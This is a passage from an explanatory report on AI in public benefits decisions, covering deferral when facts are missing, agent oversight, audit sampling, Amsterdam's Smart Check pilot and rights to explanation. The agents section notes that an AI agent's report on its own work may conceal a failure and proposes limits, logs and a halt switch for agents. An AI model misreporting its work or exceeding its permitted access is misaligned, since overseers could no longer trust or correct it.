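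All three retested models improved when they were told to answer "inconclusive" if an essential fact was missing. GPT 5.2's score rose from 30% to 90% on the incomplete questions but fell from 85% to 68% on the complete ones, because it now sometimes answered "inconclusive" when it had enough information to decide. Sonnet 4.5 still recognised only 44% of the incomplete cases.

The researchers' own method, SPEC, makes the system write a checklist before it may decide:

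1. The software finds the passages of law and guidance that bear on the claim and copies them word for word.
2. A model turns the passages into a list of what someone has to establish, without judging the claim.
3. In a second role, the model compares each item with the file. If it finds a fact that meets the requirement, it quotes it. Otherwise it marks the item as unaddressed and assesses whether the gap could change the outcome.
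4. In a third role, as supervisor, the model checks this work and can overturn it.
5. If no decisive gap remains, the system decides the claim. If one does, it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that an adjudicator should find out.

SPEC accepts what the file states unless something else in the file contradicts it, and treats anything the file doesn't mention as unknown. If the worker and the employer contradict each other on a decisive point, SPEC treats that as a gap. SPEC built on Sonnet 4.5 answered 89% of questions correctly, and its accuracy was the same for complete and incomplete questions. Without a separate supervisor, its accuracy on incomplete questions fell to 70%.

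This is good evidence that much of the problem lies in how an agency sets up the model. But the comparison with 15% exaggerates what the checklist adds, since GPT 5.2 reached 80% overall with plain instructions. The questions were also tidier than real files, where a fact may be vague or disputed and people may disagree about whether it matters. The questions cover only one programme in one state, and the method depends on a guide that the researchers can't publish.

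Real claims may lack facts more often than the test questions did. Afane and colleagues cite research in which adjudicators sought more facts in 87% of claims. If 870 of 1,000 claims were incomplete and accuracy stayed the same, the standard systems would handle only about 240 claims correctly, compared with 890 for SPEC. SPEC would still decide about 96 claims too early.

### Newer models and missing facts

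Newer models had the same weakness in a small medical study. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and gave the rest to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Three doctors, including Afrasyab, then graded 50 answers. By majority vote, only 54% dealt appropriately with the missing information, for instance by asking a question. The two independent doctors individually put the figure at 52% and 70%. Some shortened messages still contained enough information for an answer, but the result was no better after excluding them.

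Four AI models graded the same answers and approved between 66% and 84% of them, more than the stricter independent doctor did. An agency that uses one model to judge whether another is cautious enough should therefore have people check a sample of the verdicts.

A system also has to recognise when a missing fact makes no difference. Suppose the income limit is 1,400 euros a month and the cleaner's file lacks one of four weekly payslips. If the other three total 900 euros and her contract caps her weekly pay at 400, she earned at most 1,300 and qualifies whatever the fourth payslip shows. If the three total 1,100, someone has to find the fourth. In *ClinDet-Bench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions, models were poor at telling these cases apart. They became more or less cautious overall instead of identifying the cases that nobody could yet decide. In about four-fifths of the errors, the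 model had filled a gap with a plausible value and drawn a firm conclusion from it.

### What happens to a deferred case

Deferral helps only if someone then finds the missing facts. In Colorado this can take weeks, as adjudicators send questions to the worker and the employer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI tool for this work at the same department. The tool suggested points to follow up and drafted questions, which adjudicators could edit. In a randomised trial on real past claims, adjudicators rated the tool highly, and the work done with it was much better than the work in the department's old records. That comparison alone would have made the tool look like a success, but adjudicators without it did just as well and took no longer.

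The tool may have made adjudicators more consistent with one another. Magesh and colleagues had to use models that could run inside the department's secure system, so a stronger model might do better. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that AI will quickly clear the backlog that deferral creates.

Claimants have to wait while a person reviews their cases. During the pandemic, the share of American unemployment benefits that arrived on time fell from 90% to 52%. An agency should decide in advance whether it will keep paying people while their cases are pending. If it stops payments until it has the facts, someone whose case the system defers may be no better off than someone the system wrongly flags.

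### Agents that act in many steps

Suppose the agency replaces its scoring software with an AI agent that looks up the cleaner's employer, requests payroll records, compares them with her declaration, calculates a debt, writes to her and stops her payments. If the agent retrieves the records of another woman with the same name, it may carry out every later step correctly, and the letter will look well founded. An officer who reads only the letter can't see the mistake.

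Having an officer approve every step would not solve the problem. If the agent takes 20 steps for each of the 6,500 flags, an officer who spends one minute on each step needs about 2,170 hours. Even if each step is 99% reliable, about 18% of the cases will contain at least one mistake, assuming mistakes are independent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve request after request stop paying attention. Experienced software developers have also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. An agent's report on its own work may conceal a failure.

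Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that oversight has to move from checking single outputs to limiting a whole course of action and monitoring it as it happens. In the cleaner's case, the agency could let the agent read payroll records but not change them, and make it match her national identity number as well as her name. It could require an officer's approval before the agent stops a payment, and give that officer the records as well as the letter. The agency also needs a log of every step and a way to halt the agent.

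The task becomes harder when an agent works across several public bodies. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, with a language model that can look up information in state databases, and hopes it will eventually coordinate different agencies' agents. A wrong entry in one agency's records could then affect a decision at another, whose officials may not be able to inspect the source.

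Public bodies often organise oversight around one-off approvals. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Project teams went to data protection or security units when they started a project or added a new kind of data, and oversight generally stopped once they had approval. Some teams scaled back their plans before showing them to those units. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that the departments using an AI agent take over much of the continuous oversight, while some central control remains.

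Six people from a course that one of the researchers coordinated can't represent German government as a whole. The recommendation also faces an obstacle, because the six described colleagues who already had heavy workloads and saw supervising imperfect software as a further burden. Without extra time, those colleagues would be as overstretched as the officer who had 83 seconds per flag.

### Comparing the options

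The staff time in the table assumes 30 minutes for a review and two hours for a separate investigation.

| Option | Hours in the example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Review every claim | 50,000 | Few cases, each with grave effects |
| Review every flag | 3,250 | Reviewers who demonstrably improve on the system |
| Review deferred claims | 1,000 if the system defers 2,000 | A person can find the missing fact |
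| Review a random share | 500 for 1,000 claims | Checking what the system doesn't flag |
| Investigate separately | 13,000 for all flags | Accusations and other serious findings |
| Use no reviewer | 0 | Calculations and clear approvals |
| Use no system | Depends on how officials work without it | The system does more harm than its absence |

Reviewing a random sample of cleared claims corrects very few errors. If officers review 1,000 of the 93,500 claims that the software cleared, they can expect to find about four of the 400 overpayments it missed. But random review can reveal errors that officers would never notice if they saw only flagged claims.

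In a separate investigation, someone who hasn't seen the score establishes the facts from scratch. Investigators who receive only flagged claims will still know that the system flagged each one, as Dutch officials knew in the childcare benefits scandal. The agency can avoid this by including some claims that the system didn't flag.

Going without a reviewer is easiest to defend when the software can approve claims but not refuse them. Where the law permits, the agency could let it approve clear claims automatically and leave every refusal to an official. A wrong approval costs public money, but the agency can bear that loss more easily than a wrongly refused claimant can bear losing her income.

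Agencies can also combine the options. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) proposes a design in which each decision takes effect automatically, takes effect subject to spot checks, waits for a person's approval, or stays on hold. Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. No wrong decision took effect without a signal for human review, whereas two simpler systems each let five or six through. Eleven cases are too few to prove much. A system that referred every case to a person would get the same result, so such a test also has to report how many correct decisions the system held back.

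An agency can choose among these options by taking four steps in order:

1. Compare the harm done without the system, with the system alone, and with the system and a reviewer. If going without does the least harm, drop the system or find a milder use for its flags, such as a request for payslips.
2. Work out how many hours a real review takes. If staff don't have them, reduce the number of cases or limit the system to actions that are easy to reverse, and don't shorten the review.
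3. Check that the reviewer has a relevant fact that the system lacks, or can get one. If not, send the case to someone who can.
4. Measure whether the reviewer reduces harm in real cases. If not, take the reviewer out of that decision, unless the law requires one or the reviewer serves another purpose that the agency has stated.

### Decisions that people should keep

The fourth step allows for purposes other than accuracy. Green would keep people in charge of decisions that need discretion, such as those involving conflicting aims in circumstances that are hard to classify in advance. For these decisions, he would use even a trustworthy algorithm only where careful research shows that it helps. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave most of the work to the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse.

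Criminal sentencing is a strong case for human decisions. A sentence sets a penalty, but it also expresses the public's condemnation of what someone did, and a judge who merely announces a computed figure isn't condemning anyone. There is also a strong case for having a person decide whether to remove a child from home. Parents can reasonably want to face someone who has listened to them and can be persuaded to decide differently, even if a model would make slightly fewer mistakes.

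Insisting on a human decision may harm other people, however. In the hotline example, keeping the reviewers means missing 480 more children in danger, though it also spares 2,940 families a needless visit. Some families would prefer the more accurate process. Whoever insists on a human decision should publish such figures and defend the choice, as with any other decision about how to weigh one kind of error against another.

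Agencies can sometimes reduce the tradeoff by dividing the work between software and officials. In the Colorado case of the worker who quit, software could add up past wages while an adjudicator judges whether the pay cut was unreasonable. An agency could also let the system decide and have an official hear the person and explain the result. But a hearing means little if the official can't change anything, so officials should at least be able to send a case back for a fresh decision when new facts emerge.

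The argument for human decisions applies only when a person really makes the decision, so an agency can't use it to excuse errors that remain after an officer merely presses "confirm".

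## Testing before launch and auditing decisions in bulk

An agency that issues thousands of decisions has to find out how many are wrong, and why, whoever makes them. The American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw proposed a way to do this in the 1970s, in an article on "the management side of due process" and a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) explain in *The New Due Process* that he started from the people who claim benefits. Hearings and appeals protect claimants who know the rules and can gather evidence, and few claimants could do either. They cite a 1965 study of several hundred people refused welfare, only two of whom knew enough about hearings to use one.

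Mashaw wanted agencies to look for their own mistakes instead of waiting for claimants to prove them. An agency would set standards for accuracy, speed and fairness, keep checking samples of its decisions, and provide training or staff where errors recurred. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly stops the cleaner's payments because its software misreads four-weekly pay as weekly pay. A hearing might restore her money. But if auditors find the same mistake in a dozen sampled files, they can trace it to the software, and fixing the software also helps people who never asked for a hearing.

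According to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), Mashaw thought that checking every case could weaken the pressure to improve the system, because the agency would already be correcting its errors one by one. The Conference turned his proposal into a recommendation in 1973, and The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) describes a new recommendation that followed the report by Ho, Marcus and Ray. The idea has had some success at the Social Security Administration, where reviewers found that judges kept making mistakes on certain issues because the agency's policy was ambiguous, and the agency then clarified it.

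### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The most rigorous evidence on such programmes is discouraging. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of attorneys checked a random 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge when they found a legal error. Because the selection was random, *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) could compare the checked decisions with the rest, using data on nearly 600,000 cases. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won.

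Meanwhile the Board told Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from the Stanford institute where Ho is a fellow, explains that the reviewers counted errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. Veterans with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure can't be applied to all the Board's decisions. But if the reviewers had been correcting the errors that mattered to the court, the decisions they checked should have survived appeal more often than the others.

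Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had run the review office. The Board's pace also makes its accuracy figures hard to believe. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* points out that the Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94% accuracy.

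Small choices about the sample matter too. *VA Disability Benefits*, 2005 testimony by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, reports that the Board had corrected its sampling to include decisions from near the end of the fiscal year, when staff may be hurrying to meet annual targets. GAO's 2023 testimony, also titled *VA Disability Benefits*, reports that the Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate and had lost data, so GAO could not verify the rate for two of the four years it examined. The Board adopted a written procedure in December 2024, but it has refused to study whether its judges decide consistently, citing their independence.

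Random sampling allowed outsiders to discover that the reviews had no effect. The weak point was that the Board graded its own work by a standard it could relax, and reported the grade to the people who set its budget.

### From a silent run to a full launch

An agency can reduce the risk of a misleading test by deciding, before it sees any results, what counts as an error, how many cases auditors will check, and what result will stop the launch. Otherwise it can keep drawing new samples until one passes. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. If the agency draws five such samples and reports only the best one, it has about a 22% chance of reporting no errors.

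The pass mark also has to specify how to treat sampling uncertainty. Suppose the agency tolerates wrongful flags for at most 3% of correctly paid people, and auditors find 8 wrongful flags in a sample of 300 such people. The estimated rate is 2.7%, but the true rate could be almost 5%. The system passes if only the estimate has to be below the limit, but fails if the agency has to show that the true rate is below it. The agency should have to meet this stricter test for software that can stop someone's income.

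The next step is a silent run, in which the software scores real claims as they arrive, but nobody sees the scores and staff decide as usual. Investigators then establish the facts in a random sample of all the claims. This shows which errors the software and the staff make on the same claims, and how often, without exposing claimants to the software's errors. The silent run also exposes faulty data feeds, such as the one that produced wrong scores for real families in Allegheny County.

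A silent run can't show how officers will react to the scores, or whether claimants will change what they declare. The agency therefore needs a pilot in which the scores affect only some randomly chosen claims. If the pilot succeeds, the agency can launch in stages, perhaps with 1,000 claims, then 10,000, then all 100,000. Software that wrongly flags 5% of correct claims would affect about 49 people in the first stage and 4,900 at full scale. Each stage has to last long enough for the agency to find mistakes, which can take months if it learns of them only through complaints.

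### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this sequence. Caseworkers there screen each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

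Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality. The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

The city also chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much this choice matters.

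| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. The city preferred the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

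The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers for bias and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

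To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the others. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not tested for that.

In 2023 Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 live applications in a pilot whose exact dates vary between sources. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

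The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The pilot's design makes it hard to confirm how the model compared with the old method. Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the old screening completely, which left nothing to compare it with. Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications, but the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes an officer who checked the model's label afterwards, so that review was not independent.

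The pilot was also small. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the city would have needed about 3,200 applications from each group. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. That was reason enough to stop only if continuing required proof that the model was fair.

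In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The project team had wanted about 12 more months of testing. By the city's rough estimate, the project cost €500,000, and the consultancy Deloitte received another €35,000.

Testing worked here because the city found the problem after 1,600 applications rather than after years of use. But two changes would have improved the test. After correcting the model, the city went from tests on existing data to a pilot with real consequences. A second silent run on new applications might have revealed the reversed bias without subjecting anyone to an investigation. And if the city had randomly chosen which applications went to caseworkers, it would have known whether Smart Check was less fair than the process it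 went back to, which its own analysis had also found to be biased.

### How many cases to check

Once a system is in use, auditors can draw a random sample of finished cases and decide them afresh. They should not see the system's answer or the officer's. The attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals instead checked each judge's draft for errors. Reviewing a draft makes it easier to accept a doubtful decision than deciding the case from scratch does.

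The sample size limits how low an error rate the agency can claim. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so an agency whose auditors find no errors in 300 random cases can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. For other samples without errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

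Estimating an error rate takes more cases than showing that errors are rare. The usual formula for the number of cases, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where d is the margin of error. For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825. Halving the margin to half a point would take about 7,300. The total number of claims hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 1,825 cases are about as informative for a million claims as for 100,000. At two hours per case, the audit takes 3,650 hours, or two officers for a year.

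Each group that the agency wants to examine separately needs its own sample. If one claimant in 20 has a disability, the 1,825 cases will include only about 91 claimants with disabilities. If the error rate among them is 5%, the margin is about 4.5 points either way, so the auditors could hardly distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 9%. They would need about 1,825 cases from that group alone to reduce the margin to one point.

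Rare errors cause a similar problem. In the 100,000-claim example, the software misses 400 overpayments, and a random sample of 1,825 claims would contain about seven of them. From those seven, the auditors could conclude only that the total is probably between about 150 and 800. They can learn more about one kind of decision by sampling it more heavily, but then they have to weight the results. Suppose they check 500 flagged and 500 cleared claims and find 377 wrong flags and 2 missed overpayments. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 38%. But the software flags only 6.5% of all claims, so the weighted error rate is 0.065 × 75.4% + 0.935 × 0.4%, or about 5.3%.

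### Appeals and flagged cases

Appeals are a poor substitute for a sample, even though they take auditors no extra work, because people choose whether to appeal. Mashaw called the resulting selection "mysteriously selective". Suppose the agency stops payments on all 6,500 flagged claims, and that 10% of the 4,900 people wrongly flagged appeal, along with 5% of the 1,600 rightly flagged. Of the 570 appeals, the 490 from people wrongly flagged succeed. The agency could say that only 0.5% of its decisions were overturned, and a claimants' group could say that 86% of appeals succeeded. No one could tell from either figure that 75% of the flags were wrong.

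Nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received either, so appeals never reveal the 400 missed overpayments. But if most appeals come from one office or concern one rule, auditors know where to look first.

Auditing only flagged claims would give the right figure for wrong flags but would also miss the 400. Because of the selective labels problem, the sample has to include cleared claims. Amsterdam's silent run only partly solved this problem. It counted an application as correctly cleared if the model did not flag it and the caseworkers saw no need to investigate, so an error that both missed counted as a success.

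### Drift and a limit for stopping

A system that passed every test can get worse without any change to its code, because the world or people's behaviour changes. This is called drift. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may handle long COVID claims badly.

Some warning signs are easy to monitor, such as the share of claims flagged each week or the number with missing fields. They show that something has changed, but the agency needs regular audits to find out whether errors have increased. If the error rate is normally 5%, a monthly sample of 300 should contain about 15 errors, and it will very rarely contain 27 or more by chance alone. The agency could therefore decide in advance to stop acting on the software's flags if auditors find 27 or more errors.

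If the error rate doubled to 10%, the agency would detect it with this limit in the first month about three times in four. If the rate rose only to 7%, a given month's sample would reach 27 errors about one time in nine. Slow drift will always take longer to detect than a sudden failure, but combining six months of samples helps a lot. With a limit of 118 errors in 1,800 cases, the agency would detect a rise to 7% nearly four times in five.

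Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that pressure for good figures may also lead auditors to relax their standard without anyone formally changing it. Adding some old cases with agreed answers to each month's audit would help to reveal this. The agency also has to decide beforehand what will happen to claimants when it stops the software. If the fallback is to freeze every flagged claim until an officer is free, stopping the software may do more harm than leaving it running.

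### Caputo's three proposals

Caputo wants American administrative law to take account of this kind of evidence. Agencies already have to compile a record that courts can review, and his first proposal would add a "Model and System Dossier" to it. The dossier would describe what the system does, where its data come from and how often it errs for different groups. It would also cover attempts to make the system fail, the plan for detecting drift, every change to the model, the officials responsible, and anything a supplier refuses to disclose. It would have to record whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice. Higher-stakes systems would need fuller documentation, and people challenging a decision could point to gaps in it.

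Retraining a model may in effect change the rule it applies, even though nobody has amended a regulation. Caputo's second proposal would therefore require an agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects whenever it makes a material change to a model. A change would be material if it altered the results, the factors behind them, the groups affected or the model's basic structure. The agency would decide in advance how much the results must change to count.

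Totals alone can't show whether an update is material. An update could still flag 6,500 of 100,000 claims but replace 2,000 of the people flagged with others, and the agency would notice only if it ran both versions on the same claims. Smart Check's correction altered none of the 15 inputs but changed which applicants the model wrongly flagged, so it would surely have counted as material.

Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", judges would ask whether the agency had tested its algorithm to a set standard, kept monitoring it and had someone independent verify the work, rather than try to evaluate the algorithm themselves. If so, they would presume the technical side of the decision was reasonable, though a challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. An agency without a proper audit would face closer scrutiny. Caputo suggests that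 agencies' own audit units, inspectors general and GAO share the auditing, with a central body reviewing the most important systems.

This gives agencies a good reason to audit, but a court could defer to a flawed audit. The Board of Veterans' Appeals used random samples and expert reviewers, and published an accuracy rate of 94%. A court that looked only for those features would have deferred to that rate, even though it meant little. Judges would also have to ask who chose the cases, whether the auditors saw the original answer, and whether any outside measure supports the result. Caputo accepts that internal audits are not enough on their own, and concedes that his plan fails if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the systems' complexity, because the dossier would then just add paperwork.

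### Proving that the agency used the announced procedure

An audit is useful only if it examines the model the agency used. A mismatch isn't always deliberate. When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it couldn't reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes ways to prove that an agency applied the same announced procedure to everyone, which the paper calls procedural regularity. The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before making any decisions, the agency runs its software and a secret random number through a function that produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the software from the string. If the agency later shows the software and the secret number to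 a court, the court can recalculate the string and compare it with the published one. Any alteration to the software would produce a different string.

The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets the agency show that a result came from the committed software without revealing the software. The cleaner could check that this software produced her score from her own data, while the agency kept its fraud indicators secret. Such proofs take far more computing than the decision. The extra computing is manageable for a small risk model but very demanding for a large language model. For a language model, the agency could at least commit to the version, the instructions and the random numbers it used.

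Random choices need protection too. In 2011 the US State Department had to cancel the results of its visa lottery because a programming error had picked about 90% of the winners from the first two days of a month-long entry period. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an agency commit to a secret number and then combine it with one it can't control, such as the result of a public dice roll. The agency could draw its audit samples the same way, so nobody could accuse it of choosing easy cases.

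These methods prove consistency and nothing more. The Robodebt calculation would have passed, since the software applied the same false assumption to everyone.

### When the auditors are wrong

Auditors make mistakes, and these matter most when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose auditors miss 20% of wrong decisions and mark 2% of right ones as wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, they will report about 5.9%, which is close. If it is 1%, they will report about 2.8%, and most of the decisions they mark as wrong will actually be right. An agency can measure how often auditors are mistaken by having two of them review some of the same cases separately, then gathering better evidence on the cases where they disagree.

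Auditors will sometimes still differ because the law allows more than one answer. Ho, Marcus and Ray mention two disability judges in the same office, one who granted 89% of claims and another who granted 19%. Forcing a single answer on such cases would make the audit look more precise than it is. If two auditors both reject 15 decisions out of 300 and disagree about another 21, the agency can report an error rate between 5% and 12%. If the disputed cases have something in common, the agency may need to clarify its policy, as the Social Security Administration did.

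It is harder to stop an agency from setting itself an easy test, or from using audits to push decisions in one direction. In the early 1980s, a Social Security programme began by reviewing judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits. This led to lawsuits and a political backlash that ended the programme. Having outsiders run the audits makes such pressure less likely, but they may know less about the work. One compromise is to let an outside body set the standard and draw the sample while experienced officials decide the cases. Ho, Marcus and Ray also recommend checking the audit results against another measure. If courts send back decisions that passed the audit as often as unaudited decisions, the standard is probably too lenient.

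Even an excellent audit does little for most of the people the agency has wronged. In the example of 100,000 claims, a random sample of 1,825 would include about 89 of the 4,900 people wrongly flagged. The agency can correct those 89 cases, and if they share a cause, it can search the other claims for that cause. But many errors have no common cause that auditors can find. A court could learn from the audit that the software had wrongly flagged about 4,900 people, but not who most of them were.

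## Notice, appeal and repair for the person affected

Most people the software wrongly flags will get a correction only if they ask for one. First they have to know the agency made a decision, understand why, and have some way to show it was mistaken. The woman who cleans offices can show what she earned, even though she can't refute a score of 40%. The agency owes her a decision based on the facts of her own case, however accurate the software is on average.

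### Technological due process

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is an early and influential account of how automation affects these protections. American law restrained agencies in two main ways. They had to give notice and a hearing when they decided one person's case, and to publish a draft and invite comments when they made a general rule. Automated systems decide individual cases and make rules at the same time, because programmers change rules when they translate them into code, and neither safeguard catches the change. In Colorado, a programming error imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

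A hearing might expose such an error, but Citron sees two obstacles. Some systems kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so agencies could explain little of their reasoning in a notice. Hearing officers also tend to trust computers, and the law disqualifies an officer who has a personal stake in a case but not one who presumes the software is right.

Her main remedy is an audit trail that records every rule the system applied, every fact it used and who entered each fact. She would also teach hearing officers about automation bias and require them to explain in detail how far they relied on the system. She wants courts applying *Mathews v. Eldridge* to count the benefit of a correction to everyone it helps. Suppose an expert charges 20,000 euros to examine the code and finds a fault that took 500 euros from each of 1,000 people. The expert costs 40 times the sum at stake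 in one person's case, but the correction is worth 500,000 euros in all.

The systems in Citron's examples mostly applied fixed rules, so an audit trail can show the exact step that went wrong. A risk model's log shows the inputs and the score but no step that establishes an overpayment, so the agency also has to record the evidence for its finding.

### Two kinds of reasons

If the agency stops the cleaner's payments, its letter should tell her that software selected her claim, so that she knows to ask what data the software used. The letter also has to give reasons, which the agency could do in two ways.

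The letter could state that her score was 40%, mainly because of her irregular hours and a recent change of address. This may be an accurate description of the model, but she can't do much with it, because irregular hours don't break any rule.

Or the letter could state that the income limit for June was 1,400 euros, that she declared 1,320 and that her employer reported 1,520. These reasons connect the facts to a legal rule, and she can check each of them. Her payslip might show that 200 of the 1,520 euros reimbursed her for bus fares, which the rules may not count as income.

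Explanations of the model's output are still useful. The person affected might notice that her letter cites a change of address she never made, and a lawyer who collected many such letters might see the same feature in all of them. But these explanations can't replace a legal reason, because even an accurate description of the model doesn't show that she was overpaid.

### Checking explanations in California

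In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) tried to automate part of this check for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food assistance programme. A county that ends someone's CalFresh benefits must send a notice explaining the legal basis, and the researchers wanted software to determine whether the stated reason supports the decision.

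They had OpenAI's language model o1 translate the CalFresh regulations into logical rules, such as "if gross income exceeds the limit for the household's size, the applicant is not eligible". They then reconstructed the facts and the county's decision and explanation from 50 published hearing decisions, and the model translated each explanation into the same logical form. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true, compared the explanation and decision with the rules and listed the provisions involved in any conflict.

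In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His monthly income was $2,678.41 ($728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits), and the limit was $2,082. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income rule.

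They did this for all 50 cases, ten in each of five areas of law, which made 100 tests. The system was right in all of the tests on income, residency, citizenship and resources, and in 90% of those on student status. It was worse at naming the relevant provisions, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a scale where 1 means it named every relevant provision and no others.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's test doesn't establish their claim that their method reveals violations even in explanations that look reasonable to human readers. They created the violations themselves, and few readers would accept a letter that approved benefits because the applicant earned too much. The results therefore don't show that any real notice was unlawful, or that the method would find a subtle error. The test also covered only cases that depended on a single provision, and they acknowledge that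 logical rules can't fully capture discretion.

Even a perfect solver would accept a false fact. If the county had mistaken a monthly payment for a fortnightly one, its reason would still have matched the rule. A reason can also match the rule without being informative. The man had been told that his unemployment benefits wouldn't count as income, yet the sentence quoted from his notice doesn't mention them. Before sending letters, an agency could use such a tool to catch reasons that don't fit the law, but the claimant would still need the figures.

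### Rights to explanation in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR gives anyone subject to a solely automated decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check.

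The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

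For the cleaner, such an explanation might be that regular hours would have reduced her score from 40% to 10%. That would help her find a wrong input, but she would still not know why the agency thought she had been overpaid. The GDPR separately entitles her to get a copy of her data and to have errors in it corrected. With a copy of the employer's report, she could find the bus fares.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions, because it applies when an agency decides "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if an official took part. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Those elements should include the facts and the rule, though the article doesn't explicitly require this. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health,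 safety or fundamental rights. It also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides such a right. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, people probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Americans have weaker rights to their data. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and that the 20 states with such laws typically exempt government agencies. She adds that a right to correct one's own data would not fix faulty code.

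### While the case is open, and afterwards

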